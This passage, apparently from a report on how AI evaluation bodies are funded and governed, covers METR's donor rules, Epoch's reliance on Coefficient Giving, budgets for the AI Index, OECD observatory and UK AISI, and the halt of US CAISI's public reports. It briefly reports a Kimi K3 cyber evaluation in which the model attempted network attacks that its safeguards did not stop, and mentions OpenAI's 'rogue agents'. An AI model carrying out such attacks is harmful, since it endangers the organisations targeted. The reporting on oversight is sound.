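In the same fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was loose, since METR could have taken, say, 45% of its budget from people whose employers it assessed.

By March 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, METR described a rule against taking money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it generally followed much tighter restrictions in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality.

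According to METR's *Why donate?* page, the organisation now takes no gifts made "by or at the direction of" anyone who works for a frontier AI company. This rule is stricter than the earlier one because it no longer depends on the employee's rank or the size of the gift.

The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy people give through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into such a fund, gets the tax benefit immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund is then the formal donor, so a ban covering only gifts "by" employees would have been easy to avoid. Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that Anthropic works with providers of these funds. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, so if METR accepted an employee's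 shares, it could also receive a donation from Anthropic.

The ban could cost METR a lot of money. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price. Many of them care about AI safety, so METR would be an obvious recipient. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that employees could be "a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company.

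But METR also has a practical reason to refuse gifts from Anthropic's staff. Transformer reports that the revised policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, and a large gift from the company's staff would make those reviews easy to challenge. METR's influence depends on its impartiality, so giving up the money seems sensible, at least while other donors are generous.

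Money from AI companies' employees might still reach METR indirectly. Transformer expects Longview and the Astralis Foundation, both of which METR lists as supporters, to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. METR's rule clearly covers an employee who tells a fund to pay METR, but it is less clear whether it covers one who gives to a general AI safety fund whose managers then choose METR. The rule also doesn't mention investors in AI companies or former employees.

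Epoch has taken a different approach and accepts money from the companies themselves. Transformer's article on these arrangements discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so the reporting is not fully separate from the arrangements it covers.

### Why plentiful money can still be insecure

Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a two-year grant of $4,132,488 to Epoch. Good Ventures dates it to February 2025 and Epoch to April 2024, but the amounts match to the dollar. Coefficient gave more before the two years had passed, and its larger general grants to Epoch have come 10 to 18 months apart. That is a good record, but large grants eventually run out, and each renewal was a separate decision.

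To maintain a series for ten years on two-year grants, an organisation needs the first grant and four renewals. If each renewal independently has a 90% chance, the probability of getting all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An organisation that gets 96% of its donations from one donor might have to close if it lost that donor, while one with several donors giving similar amounts would have to make cutbacks if it lost one of them.

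Few people make these funding decisions. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Tuna and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient. In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced that the foundation was narrowing what it would fund, which hurt grantees in the areas it was leaving. Epoch's next large grant was twice the size of its previous one, but a foundation can stop funding a subject even if its grantees do good work.

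Epoch is also a minor item in Coefficient's budget. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. Its grants to Epoch that year come to about $26 million, or 1.3% of that total. Coefficient could stop funding Epoch with hardly any effect on its own plans, but Epoch would lose almost all its donor funding. Coefficient can easily afford to continue, so if it stops, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason.

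Other funders would struggle to replace Coefficient's funding. Its published grants for AI safety and related risks totalled roughly $400 million in 2025. Longview directed about $60 million to AI safety that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million. Epoch's October 2026 grant alone would have taken nearly two-thirds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 total. Longview has grown quickly in 2026 and could probably afford a grant of that size, but it would have to be willing to make one. Transformer reports that Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

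Both maintainers also have to compete with developers for staff. METR said in its fundraising appeal that hiring was the main limit on its work, and that fundraising limited hiring because of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. METR needs people who understand how developers train their models and make them safe, and those people can usually get a job at a developer. As pay rises, a fixed sum runs out sooner. METR lists 32 technical and operations staff. If each cost $500,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, $71 million would cover them for about four and a half years. At $1 million each, it would last just over two years. The Anthropic listing is likely to make hiring harder, because a nonprofit cannot offer shares.

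Growth adds to the risk, because an organisation that receives an unusually large grant hires more people and starts more projects, and then needs another large grant to keep them going. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving asked its global health grantees to make more ambitious plans, while calling its own increase in funding a "one-off surge". It hasn't described Epoch's October grant as a one-off, but that grant is 2.7 times as large as Epoch's previous general grant. If the next one returned to the old level, Epoch might have to dismiss people it had hired in the meantime.

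### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now trains its own AI models. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Coacci (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest the returns. Pollard cites a spokesperson as saying they did so to avoid profiting personally, but describes the nonprofit only as "undisclosed", so it is uncertain whether Good Ventures itself holds the shares.

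The stake is probably worth much more now. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. A stake worth $500 million in February would have grown to about $2.3 billion by then, assuming the nonprofit sold nothing and ignoring dilution from new shares. That is more than Coefficient expects to give away in all of 2026. Fortune's figure predates the February valuation, so the stake could be worth even more.

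In December 2025, Coefficient Giving said that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) said that much of the funding Coefficient expected depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. The announcement concerned global health and did not name the assets. AI shares are the obvious candidate, since Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy.

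TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for examining AI companies will shrink just as the case for examining them gets stronger. In reasoning about its own investments, Epoch instead expects its work to matter most when AI companies do well. Epoch is probably right that rapid progress makes measurement more valuable. But investors might sell AI shares because developers had borrowed too much or could not make a profit, even though new models were improving as fast as before. Epoch and METR would then have less money to track just as many models.

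The link is weaker for money that donors have already paid. Epoch received its October grant before Anthropic's listing and would not have to return it if the share price later fell. A fall could put at risk the next renewal of either organisation's funding and, for METR, any part of the $71 million that donors have promised but not yet paid.

New donors would not necessarily make this funding less dependent on Anthropic's share price. TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together have about $370 billion for philanthropy, or $37 billion a year at a 10% payout. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and METR's rule will prevent it from accepting their gifts even then. Epoch could presumably accept them, which would reduce its dependence on Coefficient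 but leave it relying on more people whose ability to give depends on that share price.

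## Who pays for the Stanford AI Index, the OECD observatory and the UK institute?

The AI Index is part of a university, the OECD observatory is part of an intergovernmental organisation, and AISI is part of a national government. These larger institutions employ their staff and provide their legal status, so unlike Epoch AI and METR, none of the three has to survive on its own. But the people who decide whether the work continues also have many other things to pay for.

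### The AI Index's sponsors and its place at Stanford

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the Index "an independent initiative". This refers to its editorial direction, but the Index is legally a project of the university, so a gift to it is a gift to Stanford. Stanford HAI invites unrestricted gifts to the institute, "including AI Index", and could spend such a gift on research other than the Index.

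The Index also has six supporting partners. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a third party's online summary of the report, lists them as Google, OpenAI, Infosys, Quid, the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Google and OpenAI are developers whose progress the Index tracks. Infosys, an Indian IT company, and Quid, a maker of text-analysis software, sell AI services but are not among the leading developers. Infosys was new in 2026, and the other five also supported the previous edition.

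The AI Index's list of sponsors doesn't give amounts, so OpenAI could be paying for half of the Index or a fiftieth of it. Coefficient, another sponsor, is also Epoch AI's main donor. If it stopped funding this work, the Index would lose a sponsor and might also lose Epoch's data.

The 2026 report thanks seven other organisations for contributing data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Microsoft owns both GitHub and LinkedIn, so a third large AI company supports the Index in kind. LinkedIn's records of jobs and skills are private, so if Microsoft stopped sharing them, a bigger grant from another sponsor would not restore that series.

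A steering committee of 18 leads the Index. Seven members list a Stanford post, and four have posts at companies that develop AI: Jack Clark at Anthropic, James Manyika at Google, Juan Carlos Niebles at Salesforce and Yoav Shoham at AI21 Labs. All 18 are also named as authors of the report, alongside five staff and researchers. Manyika contributed to the chapters on the economy and science, and Niebles and Shoham contributed to the one on technical performance. Clark is not listed as a contributor to any chapter.

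Sponsorship of the AI Index and seats on its committee are only loosely linked. Google sponsors the Index and has someone on the committee. OpenAI is a sponsor but has nobody on the committee, while Anthropic has a co-founder on it but is not listed as a sponsor.

Stanford's main contribution may be people whose salaries the Index doesn't have to pay in full. The report names two staff (an editor-in-chief and a research manager), three affiliated researchers and two students. Dozens of other people, many of them academics who are presumably paid elsewhere, supplied data, analysis or advice for the nine chapters. METR, by contrast, has to fund its whole staff. The Index's small core team makes it fairly cheap to produce, and losing one sponsor would probably not end it.

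Stanford also gives the Index continuity. The Index began within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, another Stanford project, and moved to HAI after the institute opened in 2019. It has since continued through changes of editor and chair.

Judging by its public descriptions, Stanford does not appear to reserve money for the Index. HAI itself depends on donations, and its directors could decide that another project deserved them more, without the agreement of the governments and companies that use the report. The steering committee could object, and its members could try to take the Index to another university, but they would need new funds and the data suppliers' consent.

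### How governments pay for the OECD observatory

The OECD has a more secure source of income. It has 38 member countries and had a budget of €903 million in 2023, according to Wikipedia's article *OECD*. That budget also covers many other areas, such as tax, schools and trade, so it doesn't show how much the AI observatory costs.

Money for work like the observatory's can come from two main sources. The first is the OECD's core budget. Under the OECD's founding convention, the members divide the general expenses by an agreed scale, which depends largely on the size of their economies. The United States pays the most, about a fifth of the core contributions in recent years. The members approve a programme of work and a budget every two years, so the observatory has to compete with the OECD's other subjects each time, but it does not have to find a new donor.

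The OECD's second source is voluntary contributions, which governments, the European Commission or foundations give for specific projects. Germany's labour ministry, for example, has paid for OECD research on AI and jobs. These contributions resemble the project grants that Epoch AI receives. They let the OECD start work that not all of its members want to fund, but when an agreement ends, the OECD has to persuade the contributor again.

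Governments also support the observatory by reporting their own policies to its database. That keeps the database cheap, but entries can become outdated even when the OECD's budget is intact. If a ministry reorganises and nobody takes over the reporting, its country's page will stay online with old policies.

The observatory gained political backing from more countries in July 2024, when the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI. Canada and France had led the partnership's creation in 2020 to bring governments and outside experts together on AI projects, and the OECD had hosted its secretariat from the start. The merged partnership began with 44 countries, including some outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil.

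The merger probably makes the observatory harder to close, because more governments have a stake in it. It helps the observatory's income less, because countries outside the OECD do not owe the core contributions that members pay. It also combines two programmes that were separate before 2024, when a government that lost interest in one could still have supported the other.

A large member's departure is the most serious threat to the core budget. If a country that paid a fifth of it left, the others would have to raise their contributions by a quarter to make up the loss:

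0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

They could cut programmes instead, and the observatory would be one of many candidates. The convention requires a departing member to give twelve months' notice, so the organisation would have time to decide what to keep. A large contributor can also do damage without leaving, because the OECD normally decides by consensus. That gives the contributor considerable power to hold down the budget or steer money away from a subject.

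### AISI's budget to 2030

AISI has the most detailed public budget of the three. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026 and is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. DSIT (2025) published its research plans up to the financial year 2029/30. The table shows AISI's planned budget beside those of three other public research programmes, in millions of pounds.

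| Programme | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 |
| UK Research and Innovation | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,589 | 9,791 | 9,986 |

AISI's budget for the four years from 2026/27 totals £240 million. The Treasury settled that sum in the June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. According to the *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) by CaSE, a group that campaigns for science funding, this was the first multi-year budget since 2022.

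AISI's planned budget fell by 9% in the first year and then stayed flat, while the other three programmes in the table grew. DSIT said AISI's money was for maintaining "current operations". If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than AISI had in 2025/26. That would be tight for an organisation whose tests become more expensive as models improve and whose staff can earn much more at a developer.

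The government changed course in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, a fifth of a package that Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at about £600 million. The Treasury's entry for AISI gives no timetable, but if the money were spread equally over the three years from April 2027, AISI's budget would rise to £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned.

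The same package included a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in model credits. AISI's £120 million is public money, whereas METR and the AI Index both receive in-kind support from developers.

The AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, about four times as many as METR, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also had more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, and it is one of METR's funders. Its website then still listed its budget as £66 million a year, although the lower figure had applied since April.

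ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, "about one-eighth" of AISI's. That is correct for AISI's basic budget of £60 million a year. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million, about eight times the US centre's allocation. With an extra £40 million a year, AISI's budget would be more than 13 times the US centre's. These ratios leave out AISI's access to public supercomputers.

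### AISI's legal position

The government can change a multi-year budget after setting it. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide, and that it might "deprioritise" work that was not producing the expected results and move the money elsewhere. That flexibility has helped AISI so far, but it could also hurt it. Five days after the Treasury announced AISI's increase, Politics Home's *Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review* (2026) reported that the government expected to cut some departments' budgets in real terms at the next Spending Review, in 2027. The Treasury could then revise AISI's figures for the later years, before the current plan ends in March 2030.

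Ministers have also changed AISI's purpose without a new law. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI also got a team for criminal misuse and closer ties to the national security services.

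A change of remit can matter as much as a funding cut to anyone who follows a series of measurements. AISI could keep all of its money and staff but stop measuring something that no longer fitted its purpose. Its work on cyberattacks fits the new remit well, so that series is probably among the safest. AISI's national security ties give ministers a reason to protect it, but also a reason to keep more of its results secret.

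In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and within days broke up DSIT, AISI's parent department. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the changes were still in progress and that the future home of the government's digital service was unclear. The next day, the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) confirmed that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026) noted that Burnham's stated priorities on taking office hardly involved technology. AISI's users therefore had little chance to see the change coming.

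The move turned out well for AISI, which is now closer to the prime minister and has been promised more money. But Burnham could have closed it in the same week by much the same means. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is better protected because the 2022 Act that created it bars ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. AISI began as a directorate within a ministry and has no Act of its own.

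In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, and that AISI was not a regulator and worked through voluntary cooperation. The committee wants AISI's access to models and to talented staff "protected and strengthened". However, the committee's formal task is to examine the business and science department, and AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office.

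New legislation would not necessarily secure AISI's future. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and that only legislation could change this. But Parliament could give that power to a minister or a regulator, leaving AISI as easy to close as before. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out plans to explore stronger legal protections through a cybersecurity bill, but these concern essential services and the reporting of AI incidents. A law to keep AISI in existence would have to do something different, such as define its duties and require it to publish.

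Until then, AISI's best protection is political support. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it, and Burnham moved it and increased its budget. Support from three prime ministers is reassuring, but a future one could withdraw it.

### How much warning users would get

AISI has planned funding for the longest period, until March 2030, but it could also close the fastest. A cut through the Spending Review would come at a time known in advance, and AISI's supporters could argue against it. A prime minister's reorganisation might give them only a few days' notice. AISI publishes its trend reports only occasionally, so a quiet decision to stop them could go unnoticed for months, because readers would not know whether the next one was late or cancelled.

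The OECD observatory would probably give the most notice before closing. Its members plan two years ahead, and many governments would have to accept its closure. Gradual decay is a greater concern for users, since nobody has to announce it. They could watch for it by checking how many countries have updated their entries in the past year.

The AI Index gives users the least information about its future. Readers of the April edition can't tell whether sponsors have committed money for the next one, and HAI could wait until the following spring to announce that there won't be one. By then the data would be a year old. A milder interruption has happened before, when no edition was dated 2020, and the Index recovered.

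These maintainers are also less exposed to the AI industry's fortunes than Epoch AI and METR, though the Index is more exposed than the other two. If AI shares collapsed, Google, OpenAI and Coefficient might all have less to give to the Index in the same year. AISI and the OECD get most of their money from taxes, which fall in a recession but don't follow a few companies' share prices. They are more likely to lose funding because a government changes its mind.

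## Why did the US government's public evaluations stop?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the US government's main AI testing centre, to stop publishing its reports on AI models. CAISI still had its budget and its agreements with developers. It was expected to keep testing models for other parts of the government, where officials could still read the results.

### From safety institute to standards centre

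At President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. The institute reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release.

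The institute's early work included national security. In November 2024 it began to chair TRAINS, a group that tests models for security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the other founding members included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

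In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained at the time about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A year later, administration officials stopped the centre's reports amid national security concerns.

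The centre kept testing under its new name. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* explains that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so it can test dangerous abilities thoroughly. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that within a week the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the deals from its website.

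### How much the centre had published

In the May announcement, NIST said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It did not say how many had been published. At least five reports on models came out before June 2026, and at least two have come out since.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Subject or main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | US | Biology, cyber and software skills; safeguards |
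| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | US | Biology, cyber and software skills |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | Shortcomings and security risks |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Cyber, software, science and mathematics |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | About eight months behind leading US models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Similar to a US model released six months earlier |
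| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Cyber skills well below those of the best US models |

If all five of the earlier reports count towards the 40, CAISI had published at most about one evaluation in eight. The true share may be lower, because NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing the agreements with American developers, which do not include DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. If the 40 covers only models tested under those agreements, the public has seen two of the evaluations, or less than 5%.

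Every report in the table since the centre's 2025 name change is about Chinese models and includes American ones only for comparison. The centre had therefore kept most of its findings about American models private for well over a year before anyone told it to stop publishing. It was entitled to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

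### What Trump ordered on 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is mainly about cybersecurity. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI.

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the part that matters for testing. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that defends civilian government networks) 60 days to set up two things.

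The first was a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The second was a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it lets other trusted partners, such as banks or power companies, use the model, and work with the government to choose those partners. Trump ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

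The order does not name CAISI or require it to stop publishing. Section 3 gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role, although CAISI already had agreements with five large developers and experience testing their models. The order also limits the classified tests to cyber capabilities, while CAISI also tests models for biological and chemical risks and for general ability.

The agencies may share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but outsiders know little even about the rules. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the testing framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

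### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while the agencies carried out the executive order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. CAISI would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies.

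Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may have been partly about which agency would control testing. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were helping to carry out Trump's AI agenda. The week before the Journal's report, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had called for CAISI to be strengthened.

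Cairncross, who gave the instruction, worked outside the Commerce Department but may already have had a say in running CAISI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, in about April to help manage the centre.

### The national security case for secrecy

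The White House has said little about why the reports had to stop, but there are strong arguments for it.

CAISI often tests models without their normal safeguards, so its results can show what a foreign intelligence service would gain by stealing a model, or what a criminal could do after bypassing its safeguards. Both could use a public ranking of American models by skill at cyberattacks to choose which one to target first.

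Secrecy can also give defenders time. A model that finds flaws in widely used software is useful both to attackers and to the people who repair it, so it matters who uses it first. Anthropic held back its model Mythos for this reason and initially gave access to only about 40 organisations, some of them so that they could look for weaknesses. Trump's order also created a clearinghouse in which the government and companies find flaws and coordinate repairs. Publishing a detailed report on a new model's best attacks could reduce the defenders' head start.

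The tests themselves are also valuable. If developers know the questions, they can train their models on them, and later scores will mean less. If they know the threshold for a covered model, they can try to stay just below it. A foreign government could use the same material to learn which attacks most worry US officials.

Publishing evaluations could also put the government's access to models at risk. Developers share their unreleased models voluntarily, and one that expected a damaging public report might stop. The order requires the government to protect the confidentiality of what developers share. An official could reasonably prefer to keep the results private rather than publish one report and lose access to the next model.

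Finally, a government cannot take back a published report. A pause during the 60 days when the agencies were deciding what to classify would have kept CAISI from releasing something they were about to make secret, and it could still have published other reports later. The danger also seemed immediate. Sy and Hudgins reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the administration forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model on security grounds that same month.

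I find these arguments persuasive for details of attacks and for unreleased American models. They are much weaker for a released model's mathematics scores, or for a plain statement that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The argument for a temporary pause also became much weaker after 1 August, the deadline for setting up the classified process.

### Senator Budd's case for publication

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking the administration to let CAISI publish (Budd, 2026). His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

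Budd argued mainly that American AI companies benefit from open research. Developers work with many outside testers, who can build on CAISI's findings when it publishes them. CAISI had also compared Chinese models with American ones and found serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped businesses avoid unsafe products. If the government doesn't publish such findings, companies can't use them when choosing a model.

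He accepted much of the security case. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage it, for example by corrupting the data that models learn from. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". That wording allows officials to withhold sensitive details, but the decision would rest with those who had reportedly stopped the reports.

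Budd also thought that the order let the NSA's director decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is ambiguous, but "such a determination", which the director makes, more naturally means deciding which models are covered.

Budd argued from competition with China and did not say that Americans need an independent check on American companies. ABC News comes closer to that argument by comparing AI evaluations to car safety tests, in which a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The comparison works well for safeguards and reliability, because buyers can use the results to choose a safer product. It works less well for attack skills, because a ranking of models by hacking ability might help a hacker, whereas a crash rating doesn't help anybody cause a crash.

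### The reports that still came out

CAISI still published some evaluations. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and CAISI (2026) published the findings on 17 July. That was less than six weeks after the Journal's story and 17 days after Budd's letter became public, but there is no evidence that the letter led to the publication.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The overall gap may have narrowed, but two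 reports are not enough to establish a trend.

These comparisons were the closest thing CAISI had to a public series. CAISI combined results from many tests into one score, using a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model scoring 400 points higher has a 91% chance.

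CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July, one week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In the second, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

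This report is hard to reconcile with the idea that any result about cyberattacks is too dangerous to publish. It said that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot could attack small, poorly defended company networks, and that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Moonshot was due to let anyone download the model only four days later. But American officials have less reason to protect a Chinese developer's secrets than an American one's, and the report may have served as a warning to defenders.

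The report gives average results for the American models with their safeguards switched off, but it doesn't name the models. Readers can see roughly how far ahead the best American models are without a thief learning which one to steal. This could be a workable compromise between Budd's position and the White House's, but it makes results harder to compare from one report to the next. Readers can still estimate Kimi K3's lag from a chart with a trend line for American models, but they can't tell which models the averages cover. If the next report also gives an average for "the most cyber-capable" models, a change might come from better models or from a different selection.

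### Three directors and a new name

CAISI's leadership was unstable during this period. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* says he was reportedly pushed out after four days. Mitchell instead says the department picked someone else while Burns was still being hired. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, which may have made a former employee a difficult choice, but the department did not give this as a reason.

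The government appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, as director of CAISI. Fall resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST then became acting director as well, and still held both jobs in November. This left CAISI with nobody whose only job was to argue for its work, though even a permanent director might not have been able to resist the White House.

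The centre's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean that the centre now tests only systems more intelligent than people. The name probably changed in the autumn, since NIST last edited its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and Reuters was using the new name by 12 October.

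CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is small for an organisation that tests models from five of the largest developers. In October, Coefficient Giving granted Epoch AI more than twice that amount.

### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters reported plans to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plans to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

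Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please AI companies. A technical agency can report unwelcome results more easily if its staff don't answer to the president's political advisers. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding so far, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change because they can't compare the official account with an unpublished evaluation.

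Others think that the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it, and the White House has shown that it is willing to make a developer disable a model. CAISI was easy to overlook in its former position, as when the executive order gave the main testing role to other agencies.

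Both could be right, since the centre might gain influence within the government while becoming less independent of it. But the move looks bad for the public record. The senior staff would report to two officials, and one of them, Cairncross, was reportedly among those who stopped the publications. The new arrangement doesn't require him to reverse that decision, though he could.

### Access without publication

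CAISI's access to models was growing when it lost permission to publish. It had reached agreements with three more developers only a month earlier. Better access had made its work more valuable to the government, and quite possibly more sensitive, but had not given the public any right to see that work.

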